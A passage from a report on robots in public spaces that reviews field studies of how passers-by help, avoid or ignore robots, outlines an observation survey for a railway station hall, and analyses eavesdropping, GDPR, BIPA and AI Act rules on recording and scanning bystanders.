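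In 15.5 hours at three places, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Foot traffic estimates imply that about 13,200 people went by, so the robot got help about once for every 455 passers-by. The rate was about one in 930 on the busiest path, where 28 people passed each minute, and roughly one in 200 at the two quieter places. The crowd may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers also changed the robot during the study, adding a waving flag and later a beep. The beep made more people look up, some of them from their phones, but it didn't significantly increase help. Operators considering a louder greeting should remember that it may distract more people without getting the robot much more help.

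Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and left. Nine hadn't realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in difficulty but didn't help. Five of these thought of it as somebody else's property, and one said it would be rude to touch it. People who look indifferent on video can therefore be acting out of politeness.

*SSUP-HRI* (Bu and Ju, 2024) describes two rubbish bins on wheels that roamed Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, for two hours in the early afternoon on five days. The 15 hours of video from the robots' cameras contain 274 interactions, and in 118 of them someone threw something away. The robots could not speak, but 18 individuals or groups tried to talk to them. The annotators concentrated on explicit interactions, so a person who moved her chair to avoid a bin might not appear in the count.

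The most relevant study of a talking robot is *What Drives You to Interact* (Koike, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put a 27-centimetre humanoid called Sota next to the map in an Osaka shopping mall for two days. It worked without a human operator and used the language model GPT-4o to answer questions and give directions. In 17 hours of video, the researchers found 232 interactions involving 565 people. They counted an interaction whenever somebody stopped to look at the robot, whether or not they spoke.

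In 69 of the 232 groups, nobody started a conversation. Of the 163 groups that did, 110 ran into a failure, most often because the person and the robot talked over each other. The robot gave wrong directions 18 times. In 11 cases it misrecognised speech or responded to something that wasn't meant as input, often because curious visitors were talking about the robot with their companions. Only 28% of the groups seemed to want directions, so a station operator who counts everyone who stops as a satisfied customer would badly overestimate the demand for help. Others were testing the robot, were curious about it, or were showing it to a child.

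*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) covers three days with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, in a large working church in Britain. The robot conducted an exit survey and answered questions about the church's history in six languages. The observations come from one researcher's field notes, without video, so there are no figures for how often people behaved in particular ways. But the notes describe people whom other studies tend to leave out.

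Some visitors stood in front of the robot, let it talk, said nothing and walked off. Others read the large information sign and left. Some potential users saw someone already standing there and decided not to wait. Tourists leaned on the microphone's plinth to photograph the building, and some stepped into the cordoned area among the cables. A crowd around one conversation disrupted the flow of people through the church. One visitor was happy to talk to ChatGPT on a phone but did not want others to see them using AI in public. Another feared that the robot would start speaking and spoil the quiet, and also did not want people looking at them.

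Visitors could avoid the Furhat by staying away from it. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot called Tiago that went to people in their offices without warning. Thirteen people refused to interact with it, including one who put his headphones back on, and the occupants of one office were very angry to find it in their doorway. One busy woman went to the researchers' office to ask whether she had to take part. She didn't have to, but her question suggests that some people who answer a robot politely may think they have no choice.

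### Who drops out of the count

Suppose that 95 of the 100 users in the invented station say the robot was helpful. The operator can truthfully report 95% satisfaction, but those 95 people are 1.9% of everyone who passed. The satisfaction figure doesn't measure how the other 4,900 people reacted, so it could be the same even if the robot annoyed all of them.

Even counting bystanders' lost time, the robot might save more time than it takes. If half of the bystanders each lose one second walking around it, they lose about 41 minutes a day in total. If the robot saves each user two minutes, users gain 200 minutes. Most of the lost seconds hardly matter, but the average doesn't show the occasional person who misses a train or falls. The people who gain time are also mostly not the ones who lose it, so the total doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair.

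Data on how people respond to robots can miss those who avoid them. The count in Ulm included only people who walked through the whole area where the robots worked, so it excluded anyone who turned off into a side exit. That is sensible for measuring paths, but it would also exclude someone who took the side exit to avoid a robot. A person who knows the robot is there may use another entrance from the start, and no camera in the hall can record that decision.

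People who fall silent are even harder to find. If Ana stops talking about the scan as she approaches the robot and resumes by the stairs, a video shows only a woman and her brother walking past a robot. None of the counts above has a category for people who stop talking. Operators shouldn't assume that this never happens, especially where a robot visibly listens.

Unasked help is also easy to misread as a sign of affection or success. Yu and colleagues found that helpers often enjoyed themselves, but warn that a robot's visible weakness could put an unfair burden on the public. The restaurant worker with the cones had less choice than the students in Sydney, since the robot was coming through his workplace. Helping may also be less charming for a station cleaner who might have to do it ten times a shift than for someone who does it once.

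Some people find it difficult or impossible to get out of a robot's way. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024), in *What we Learn on the Streets*, interviewed three representatives of Starship. One said that a walker can step off the pavement, but a wheelchair user, like the robot, can't easily leave a kerb and get back on. The company had also considered what would happen if a robot made an older person fall, and the interviewee who raised this knew of no major incident so far. Wheelchair users had been more vocal as a group, and Starship worked with them in most places. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss infer that less organised people affected by the robots, such as human couriers, may get less consideration.

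One interviewee said the company knew about only "one percent of interactions", the formal ones with customers. The figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but it has a sound basis, because passers-by have no app, no order and usually no way to tell the company what they thought.

Self-selection also affects the research. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* describes a 2019 experiment in which a notice board told people that they were being recorded and could ask to have their data removed. According to the paper, the notice may have put some people off, but the effect was probably minimal because nobody asked for deletion. That inference is weak, because someone who read the notice and hurried past had already avoided the robot and may not have wanted to spend more time on it by making a request.

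### Novelty and hidden operators

Studies that last two or three days mostly show how people react to a robot that is new to them. Visitors film it, test it with silly questions and call their friends over. After a robot had been in central Seoul for a year, almost nobody stopped for it. But novelty doesn't guarantee attention. Yu and colleagues expected more interest on a campus that had no mobile robots, and were surprised by how many people walked past.

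Familiarity can also make encounters smoother. In Estonia, drivers and Starship robots at first waited for each other at crossings. The drivers then learned that the robots would keep waiting, and went ahead. A commuter who passes the station robot twice a day on 220 working days meets it 440 times a year. She may well learn to walk around it without thinking, but a greeting that was pleasant in the first week could be maddening by the hundredth time she hears it. None of the short studies can show which effect would be stronger.

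Who controlled the robot also matters. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself.

| Study | Who controlled the robot | How it communicated |
|---|---|---|
| *Encountering autonomous robots on public streets* | Its own software, with staff monitoring from afar | Mainly movement and lights |
| Cheon and Shin | Its own software | A horn or a fixed phrase |
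| Brown and colleagues | Its own software, with cleaners taking over at times | Mainly movement |
| Bu and Ju | Hidden researchers | Movement only |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden researchers | A flag, a beep and set phrases on a screen |
| Blair and colleagues | Its own software | Spoken survey and answers |
| Koike and colleagues | Its own software | Fixed greetings, with GPT-4o for replies |

The findings about giving way should apply fairly well to a robot with a language model, because people have to walk around its body whatever software it runs. The findings about conversation apply much less, because the robots in Manhattan had human operators who could interpret a wave or a turned back. Bu and Ju wanted the operators to respond as people would expect. An autonomous robot will probably make mistakes that those robots didn't, so it may do worse than remotely operated trials suggest.

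Sota provides the best evidence on conversation, but it was a small, stationary tabletop robot whose software switched on speech recognition only when someone came close. A guide robot that listens across a station hall would probably respond to unintended speech more often. Newer models might handle interruptions better, but they could also fluently answer remarks that an older system would not have understood. Koike and colleagues add that a mall attracts people with time to spare, and that reserved public behaviour in Japan may have affected the results. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* also reports greater acceptance where a robot's behaviour fits local norms. Results from Osaka and Seoul cannot substitute for data from a Polish station, so an operator there would need to make its own count.

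### A survey of the station hall

Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, advise visiting a site in person and choosing the site and robot together, because small wheels that suit a museum's marble floor do badly on cobbles. Their 48-topic list draws on their own deployments and interviews with six other researchers. It is mostly a guide to running a deployment, and the station operator also needs a baseline to find out what burden the robot places on other people.

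A reasonable plan is to observe the same spot without the robot, then with the robot switched off, and then with it working. The change between the first two rounds comes from putting an object in the hall, and any further change comes mainly from what the robot does. The operator should repeat the last round after a couple of months, when regular travellers have become used to the robot. Trained observers with a tally sheet can do most of this without recording anyone.

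Observation hours should follow the train timetable. Over a 16-hour day, 5,000 people average about five a minute, but if one train sends 300 passengers through the hall in three minutes, the rate is 100 a minute, and the robot's queue may block the way to the stairs. Observers should therefore cover the morning and evening peaks, train arrivals, a quiet period, the last trains, a weekend, and a day with cancelled trains or a football crowd. Trials on dry weekday afternoons would miss most of these conditions.

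In each period, they can count:

- everyone who enters the hall, including people who take a longer route or a different exit
- people who look at the robot, change path, slow down or stop abruptly, with a separate tally for each
- pairs who are talking as they approach, and whether they are still talking as they pass, without noting any words
- people the robot speaks to, and how many of them answer, ignore it or move away
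- people who move a bag, clear a path or explain the robot to someone else
- minutes that station staff spend moving the robot, answering questions about it or dealing with its queue

Two observers should sometimes count the same people and compare results, because the coders in Ulm often disagreed even about simple things like a change of path. The baseline is especially important for the conversation tally, since people also stop talking to look at the departure board.

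A small sample will miss rare harms. If observers watch 300 people and nobody stumbles, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (a common statistical rule divides three by the number observed). In a hall with 5,000 people a day, that would be 50 stumbles a day. The operator needs a log of incidents throughout the deployment, and staff should be able to add to it without proving that the robot was at fault.

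The same problem applies to small groups. If one passer-by in 200 uses a wheelchair, 25 come through each day, but a sample of 300 people would contain only one or two. The operator should pay wheelchair users, blind travellers and people who walk with a frame to try the routes past the robot at a busy time. It should also look for parents with prams, travellers with heavy luggage, and anyone who spends hours in the hall, such as kiosk staff, cleaners and homeless people. *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations*, an interview study, also mentions people who were afraid to approach, speech that was hard to hear in noisy places, and weak support for less common languages. Someone with any of these problems may look uninterested even though she would have liked help.

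Finally, an interviewer should stand near the far exits, out of the robot's range, and ask people who didn't use it whether they noticed it and whether it changed anything they did. Many will say no, and some will be too rushed to answer, but this is one of the few ways to hear from someone like Ana, who may have stopped talking for ten seconds and then gone to catch her train.

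## What the law says about recording strangers

An operator that has surveyed its hall still needs to know whether the law allows it to switch on the robot's microphones and cameras. Legislators wrote most of these rules with telephone taps, hidden tape recorders and security cameras in mind, so applying them to a talking robot takes some interpretation. Ana's remark to her brother about the hospital scan is a good test of each rule because neither of them was speaking to the robot.

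### Eavesdropping law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intentionally intercept other people's conversations with a device. Under its one-party consent rule, recording is lawful if the person recording takes part in the conversation or if one participant has agreed, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, require the consent of everyone in the conversation.

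The difference matters much more for users and their companions than for people the robot only overhears. When a traveller asks for a platform, the operator can argue that it is a party to the conversation, speaking through the robot. When Ana talks to her brother, neither has agreed to be recorded and the robot isn't taking part, so the recording fails even the one-party test.

The operator's better argument is that the Act doesn't protect Ana's words. It protects speech only if the speaker shows that she expects no interception and the circumstances justify that expectation. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), police had hidden a microphone at a grave to record relatives speaking there. A federal appeals court considered how loudly the relatives spoke, who else could hear, how likely a listener was to report the words, what the speakers did to shield themselves, whether hearing them took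 special equipment, and the place, and it ruled against them. Ana, speaking at normal volume in a busy hall, would probably lose too. She would have a stronger case if she had stepped aside and lowered her voice and the robot had still picked up words that no passer-by could make out.

California's main rule on recording conversations is section 632 of the Penal Code. It forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication," whether face to face or on a call, unless all parties consent. A communication is not confidential if the speakers may reasonably expect others to overhear or record it.

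In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), the Northern District of California applied that test to a talking machine. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice run by an outside firm, ConverseNow. The firm argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Judge Susan Illston found that the personal and financial details were enough for the case to continue. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that the firm broke the law.

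Ana's medical news is more sensitive than Taylor's pizza order, but Taylor was on the telephone, while Ana was in a public hall where strangers could hear her. The setting would probably hurt her case more than the sensitivity of the news would help it. A sign saying that the robot records might weaken her case further, because the operator could argue that nobody nearby could reasonably expect not to be recorded. If that argument succeeded, the conversation would lose its protection even though nobody had agreed to be recorded.

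Other states that require everyone's consent apply different tests. Massachusetts forbids secretly recording speech whether or not the speaker could reasonably expect privacy, so Ana would have a stronger case there if she didn't know the robot was recording. Illinois forbids secretly recording private conversations.

In *People v. Superior Court* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a recording is intentional if the person wants to capture a confidential conversation, or knows with substantial certainty that the equipment will do so. After a week of logs full of bystanders' speech, the invented robot's operator could hardly claim that it meant to record only its users and captured Ana's words by accident. Ana would still have to show that her own conversation was confidential.

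Californians can sue under the California Invasion of Privacy Act for $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. A committee analysis (California Assembly, 2026) describes a surge of suits under the act over the tracking of website visitors. The legislature passed SB 690 in 2026 to restrict some of those suits. According to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*, the bill does not limit private suits under section 632 or the wiretapping rule in section 631.

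### Whether the robot is part of the conversation

When Ana's brother asks for the Kraków platform, he knows he is talking to the station's robot, but he may not know that a separate company is processing his voice. American courts disagree about whether that company is a third party to the conversation.

Some judges treat a supplier as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder the client has bought. That works well for a firm that only stores recordings for the client. Others treat the supplier as a third party that needs consent if it is capable of using the words for its own purposes. Illston took this approach in *Taylor*, because ConverseNow's website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products. She relied partly on an older case in which a woman let a friend listen in on a call with her former husband. In that case, the California Supreme Court objected to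 an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

Holland & Knight (2026) describe a similar ruling about Invoca, a company that analyses calls for key phrases and sentiment. In August 2026 a judge applied the same approach to Otter.ai, a note-taking program that joins online meetings and transcribes everyone. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter argued it merely served the host who had switched it on. The judge let the case go forward because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations to develop its own models. This is the nearest precedent for a robot that listens to a group after only one member has chosen to use it. But Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs had failed to show a reasonable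 expectation of privacy, and Ana's position is also weakest on this point.

Federal claims against suppliers are less predictable. In January 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim against the call platform RingCentral and a dental company that used it. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the federal wiretap claim against Otter can proceed along with the California one. In *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies Building and Deploying Conversation*, Barnes & Thornburg expects plaintiffs suing Granola, another note-taker, to have a harder case under federal law, since a user's consent may satisfy the one-party rule.

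These arguments barely help the operator when the speech is overheard. A supplier that counts as an extension of the operator can claim only the operator's position, and the operator is not a party to the conversation between Ana and her brother. The robot would become a party if one of them included it in the conversation, but standing nearby doesn't make it one.

The rulings on suppliers also suggest a contract term that lets the company hosting the model use recordings only to answer the traveller. With that term, and no technical means of keeping the recordings, the company looks more like a tape recorder. If its standard terms allow it to train on recordings, the operator may be exposing both companies to claims from the operator's own users.

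### Criminal law in Germany and Poland

Under Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, anyone who, without authority, records another person's words that were "not publicly spoken", or uses such a recording or passes it on, faces up to three years in prison or a fine. This applies even to someone who secretly records their own conversation, so Germany in effect requires everyone's consent. A separate clause forbids using a listening device to hear non-public words that were not meant for the listener.

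Words are non-public when the speaker addresses a limited circle of people, as Ana does when she talks to her brother, so they can be non-public even in a public place. German courts have disagreed about people who filmed police officers in the street with the sound on. A court in Osnabrück held in 2021 that words spoken where any passer-by could hear them were in effect public, but a higher court in Zweibrücken upheld a conviction in 2022. A quiet family conversation has a better claim to protection than an officer's instructions to a crowd, but an operator shouldn't assume that either line of cases settles the question for a robot.

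A robot that saves audio clearly makes a recording, while one that transcribes speech and deletes the audio may avoid the recording offence but could still count as a listening device. The law is unsettled on whether such a robot "listens" if no human reads the text. The offence requires intent, and prosecutors generally act only if the victim files a request, which is difficult if the victim never finds out.

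The invented station is in Poland, where Article 267 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to use a listening device, or other equipment or software, to obtain information the user is not entitled to. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The offence depends on the user's purpose, so an operator that picks up Ana's speech while trying to hear a traveller has a better defence than it would in Germany. Its defence would be weaker if it kept and analysed the overheard speech. For ordinary deployments in Poland, data protection law is likely to matter more.

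### The GDPR in a station hall

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to any information about a person who is identified or could reasonably be identified. It has no exception for public places. A clear image of Ana's face and a recording of her voice are both personal data. A transcript that mentions her appointment with Dr Nowak on Thursday can be too, even if the sound is deleted and "speaker 2" replaces her name. The GDPR also covers very brief processing, so it still applies to a robot that deletes its recordings after five seconds, although deletion reduces the harm.

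The operator is normally the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that hosts the model and acts only on the operator's instructions is a "processor". If the supplier uses the recordings to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The same contract term therefore matters in Kraków and California, although a Californian judge may consider what the supplier could do, whereas its role under the GDPR depends on what it decides to do.

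Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent won't work for 5,000 people a day, so a private operator will usually turn to "legitimate interests". A public authority can't use this basis for its official tasks and would need one grounded in a public duty. To rely on legitimate interests, the EU's Court of Justice requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the rights of the people affected not override it.

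Helping travellers find their trains is plainly a legitimate interest. A commercial interest can also qualify if it is lawful, as the Court accepted in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors. So the robot's operator easily passes this part of the test, even if it earns advertising revenue.

Necessity is more demanding, because the operator has to consider less intrusive ways to achieve the same aim. Keeping a few seconds of sound on the robot may be necessary to catch the start of a question. Sending all the speech in the hall to a server is harder to justify if software on the robot could first work out who is speaking to it. A button that starts the microphone would be less intrusive still, though it could exclude people who can't see or reach it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, recommends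 in its guidelines on voice assistants that designers filter out background voices. If a filter can do this well, an operator can't easily call the unfiltered recording necessary.

The balancing part depends on how the processing affects people and whether they could reasonably expect it. Ana may expect security cameras at a station, but probably not a machine that understands her conversation. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, a sign announcing the recording doesn't change what people can objectively expect.

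Whether the station robot passes all three parts depends on how it uses what it records. A short buffer that the robot overwrites and no one listens to probably passes, as does keeping a user's question until the conversation ends. Storing bystanders' speech to improve the product probably fails, because willing users could supply speech instead. Counting visitors could pass or fail, depending on whether the robot reduces the images to a number before anyone can trace them to a person.

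Ana's remark also involves health information, a special category of data that the GDPR bars companies from processing unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. That case concerned people's online activity. If the ruling were applied strictly to a microphone in a station hall, even a short buffer would be legally doubtful, because the microphone would probably pick up someone talking about their health. Regulators might well accept immediate deletion, but the judgment gives the operator a strong reason to discard overheard speech before transcribing it.

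### Telling people, and walking a robot at home

People have a right to know who is collecting their data, for what purpose, on what legal basis, for how long, and who receives it. The GDPR has one set of rules for data collected from the person and a more flexible set for data obtained elsewhere. A robot's operator might prefer the more flexible rules, since bystanders don't knowingly give the robot data.

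The Court of Justice ruled out that argument in December 2025 in a case about Stockholm's public transport company. Ticket inspectors wore body cameras that recorded continuously and overwrote the footage unless the inspector pressed a button. The Court held that the camera collects data directly from the people it films, so the operator has to inform them at the time. It accepted a layered notice, with the most important points on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. A robot that films people as it moves through a station is very similar to an inspector wearing a body camera.

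The Swedish regulator fined the company in 2021. It thought a one-minute rolling buffer was too long for cameras meant to prevent threats, and that 15 seconds would be enough. This isn't a general limit, and even 15 seconds would be hard to justify for a robot that only needs to catch the first word of a question.

An operator that systematically monitors a public area on a large scale must also write a data protection impact assessment before it starts. If recordings leave the EU, it must ensure they remain protected. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for transferring European users' data to China. The security tests on Unitree's G1 did not show that it sends bystanders' voices to China, but an operator can't rely on that result without checking its own robot.

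The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption may not cover private owners whose robots record in public. In *Ryneš* (2014), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, a Czech man had put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and it helped police identify two suspects. The Court held that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household matter, but added that his wish to protect his family and property could count as a legitimate interest.

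The GDPR applies to someone who takes a robot for a walk and records the neighbours, but usually not to someone whose robot stays at home. Edward's owners run a business, so they could not use the GDPR's household exemption. Polish copyright law also generally requires a person's permission before anyone distributes their image, unless the person is only a detail of a larger scene, such as a crowd. That exception may cover a shopper in the background of one of Edward's videos, but probably not a shopper whose startled face is the joke.

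Some of these rules may change under the "Digital Omnibus", which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. The proposal also includes a limited exception for sensitive data left in AI systems, if the developer tries to avoid and remove it. An operator could use both changes to argue that it isn't responsible for a nameless voice recorded in a hall. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. Operators have to follow the existing definition unless an amendment takes effect. The EU also adopted new procedures for cross-border complaints in 2025, which apply from April 2027 and don't change what a robot may record.

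### Faces and voices that identify people

Under the GDPR, a photograph is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that allows unique identification, for example by turning a face into a template to compare with others. Using such data to identify someone falls under the same ban as using health information. For a commercial robot, the only realistic exception is explicit consent.

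The EDPB's video guidelines give the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the camera has to scan every guest to find them, so the system is unlawful unless all the other guests have consented too. A station robot that used face recognition to greet returning users by name would have the same problem. So would one that used it to remember who had opted out, since it would have to scan everyone, including the people who had opted out. For voices, the EDPB recommends running identification only when the user starts it, rather than constantly analyzing everyone within hearing.

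The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, is the best-known biometric law in the United States. It requires a private company to give people written notice and get a written release from them before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of the face, hand, retina or iris. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent.

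On 9 October 2026, two customers filed proposed class actions under BIPA against the delivery robot companies Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face* that one man had received a delivery from a Coco robot and the other had received three from Serve robots. They allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands in three dimensions when they unlocked the compartments. According to TechRadar's *Sidewalk surveillance*, neither man had asked for a robot in the ordering app, so they were less willing users than the word "customer" suggests.

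The more important allegation for bystanders is that the robots also scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they meet on the sidewalk. The plaintiffs also allege that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to others. Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so could not have shared any. Serve says it uses its sensors to navigate safely and does not identify individuals. The plaintiffs seek $1,000 for each negligent violation, $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and court orders requiring the companies to comply. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026.

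*Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024) concerned a man who had never used Facebook. His friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's software had turned his face into a string of numbers, called a "face signature", to check whether it matched a user. A lower court had thought it unreasonable to make a company get consent from total strangers. The federal appeals court rejected this because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data. The law therefore covers people on a sidewalk even if they have never heard of Coco or Serve.

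But the man lost. The court held that BIPA covers only data that can identify a person, and Meta had given undisputed evidence that its face signatures could not identify people who weren't users. The signatures lasted a fraction of a second, but the judges expressly left open whether creating a real biometric identifier and almost immediately deleting it would count as collecting it. That question therefore remains unsettled for operators with a short buffer. The judges also approved earlier reasoning that what matters is whether the data could identify someone, whatever the company does with them. Serve's statement that it doesn't identify anyone might therefore not be a complete defence, and its lawyers would need evidence about whether its scans could be used to identify people.

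Goldman (2024) points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that the judgment doesn't settle how BIPA should be read, because BIPA is an Illinois statute and the court that decided the case sits in the western United States. An Illinois court could read the law more broadly.

Voices raise the same issue for talking robots. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that software may create one when it attributes speech to a particular individual. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a judge had found a real factual dispute over whether Meta could identify people by their voices. National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026) describes a suit against Fireflies.AI over alleged voiceprints of meeting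 participants who had never signed up for its product. A robot has to compare voices to label Ana as "speaker 2". The *Zellmer* reasoning should help the operator if the comparison data disappear with the conversation and can't be linked to her later, but it probably won't if the robot can recognise her on another day.

Illinois reduced the possible damages in 2024, though they are still large. The state's Supreme Court had held that every scan counted as a separate violation, but the amended law limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A federal appeals court applied the limit to older cases too, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). If the invented robot stood in a private Chicago station and negligently scanned the faces of the same 4,900 bystanders every day for a year, they could claim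 $4.9 million at $1,000 per violation, compared with about $1.8 billion under the old rule.

Companies often settle before a court decides what the law means. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) lists a $68 million settlement over Google Assistant recordings in January 2026, and $1.375 billion that Google paid to Texas over voiceprints and face geometry, among other claims. The list comes from lawyers who are suing Google again, and a settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, but these sums show why an American operator may take voice data more seriously than the few court rulings alone would warrant.

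### Disclosing AI and reading emotions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. People must learn this by the first interaction at the latest. A metal robot with a synthetic voice may be obvious enough to need no disclosure. Disclosure is more useful if the robot looks very human or a visitor can't see it. The duty concerns only people who interact with the AI, so it doesn't cover Ana while she walks past.

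The rule on emotion recognition reaches further, because from the same date anyone who uses such a system must inform the people "exposed" to it, which would include bystanders whose faces or voices it analyses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. This covers software that infers from Ana's shaky voice that she is frightened, but not software that infers it from a written transcript, although Ana might find that equally intrusive. Detecting that someone is smiling is also outside the definition, unless the system then infers that she is happy.

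If Edward's software infers moods from voices or faces, as its owner's talk of feeling emotions implies, whoever runs the robot should tell the people around it. If the software only adapts to angry words, this part of the Act probably doesn't apply. It isn't clear from the marketing claim which of these the software does, and the two are hard to distinguish in an audio language model that processes tone along with words.

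Since 2 February 2025 the Act has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A station hall is a workplace for its cashiers and cleaners, so an operator could perhaps lawfully analyse a customer's frustration but would have to prevent the robot from analysing the cashier's. The Act classes the emotion recognition it allows as high-risk, which brings heavier duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, but it did not propose delaying the duty to inform people.

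### A hospital robot in a separate room

Data protection concerns can limit how a robot is used. The EU-funded SPRING project developed ARI, a full-sized humanoid robot, to give directions and information to elderly patients at the Broca Hospital in Paris, and tested it with more than 100 patients, companions and staff. Willmer (2025) reports in *Robo-companion* that, because of data protection concerns, the robot had to stand still in a separate room instead of moving around the hospital.

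Keeping the robot in its own room was a sensible way to protect bystanders. In the corridor of a hospital for people with Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions, a recording could pick up a lot of health information, and some of the people there may be unable to understand a notice or give consent. In the separate room, almost everyone the robot heard had come to see it or was with someone who had. People could opt out by staying out of the room, without missing an appointment.

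Using a separate room also made the trial less informative. The project wanted a robot that could tell when someone was speaking to it in a busy place, and the room removed many of the passing conversations that make this difficult. Patients with trouble walking had to reach the robot before it could help them find their way. Willmer quotes the project's coordinator celebrating the first system able to interact with two people, which is progress but still far from handling a crowded hall. An operator can't assume that a robot approved for a closed room is legally or technically ready for the corridor outside.

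Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, on the assumption that medical privacy law will cover it. Visitors aren't patients, so if the same scan captures a patient and his wife in a waiting room, BIPA could cover her information but not his.

### Where bystanders remain uncovered

The table shows how these laws apply to a privately operated robot in a busy hall. The GDPR and the AI Act apply throughout the EU, including Germany and Poland.

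| Jurisdiction | Recording Ana's remark to her brother | Scanning her face or voice | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | A crime if she could reasonably expect no interception, which is doubtful in the hall | No general biometric law | Prosecutors, and Ana by suing |
| California | Needs both speakers' consent if the conversation was confidential, also doubtful | Sections 631 and 632 do not deal with it | Prosecutors, and Ana for $5,000 |
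| Illinois | Needs both speakers' consent if the recording was secret and the conversation private | Written notice and release, if the data can identify her | Ana, for $1,000 or $5,000 under BIPA |
| Germany | Probably a crime if the operator saves the sound intentionally | GDPR and AI Act | Prosecutors, usually at her request |
| Poland | A crime if the purpose was to obtain information without entitlement | GDPR and AI Act | Prosecutors, at her request |
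| European Union | Brief buffering is arguable, storage probably unlawful | Explicit consent for identification, notice of emotion recognition | Data protection authorities, and Ana if she suffered damage |

The widest gap in American law is for ordinary overheard conversation. The federal and Californian tests depend largely on whether other people could hear, so they treat a listener who forgets much the same as a machine that keeps a searchable transcript. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) doesn't help if the robot saves a bystander's words without creating a voiceprint. It also excludes photographs, so a company could store and sell ordinary video of a sidewalk as long as it didn't scan faces itself. A buyer who later ran face recognition on the video could be liable under BIPA, but the people in it probably wouldn't learn of the sale.

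Bystanders' legal protection can depend more on who runs the robot than on what it does. BIPA does not cover state and local agencies, or contractors while they are working for those agencies. If the city operates the station, or hires a company to run the robot there, 4,900 bystanders a day may lack a right to sue that they would have in a shopping mall across the street.

European law covers far more, but Ana still has to find out that something happened. She can ask the operator for a copy of her data, but it may truthfully reply that it can't tell which voice is hers, and the GDPR doesn't require it to collect more information just to identify her. If she proves a violation, she gets compensation only for damage she actually suffered, which can include distress. BIPA doesn't require proof of damage, so an American with a valid claim may recover more for a harmless scan than a European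 does for an hour of stored conversation. European regulators can, however, impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These laws are little use against a robot that keeps bothering people but records nothing, and one unwanted remark is unlikely to count as harassment anywhere. A station owner can set conditions in its contract with the operator, and a city can set them in a permit. Without such conditions, a robot may lawfully greet all 4,900 people who wanted nothing from it, and may greet them again the next day.

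## Notice, refusal and complaints

Bystanders can rely on their legal rights, or on any conditions a station owner adds by contract, only if they know what the robot is doing, can refuse it and can find someone responsible for it. They have little time for this. A traveller walking at about 1.3 metres a second who spots the robot from 15 metres away comes within five metres of its microphones in less than eight seconds.

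### Signs, lights and announcements

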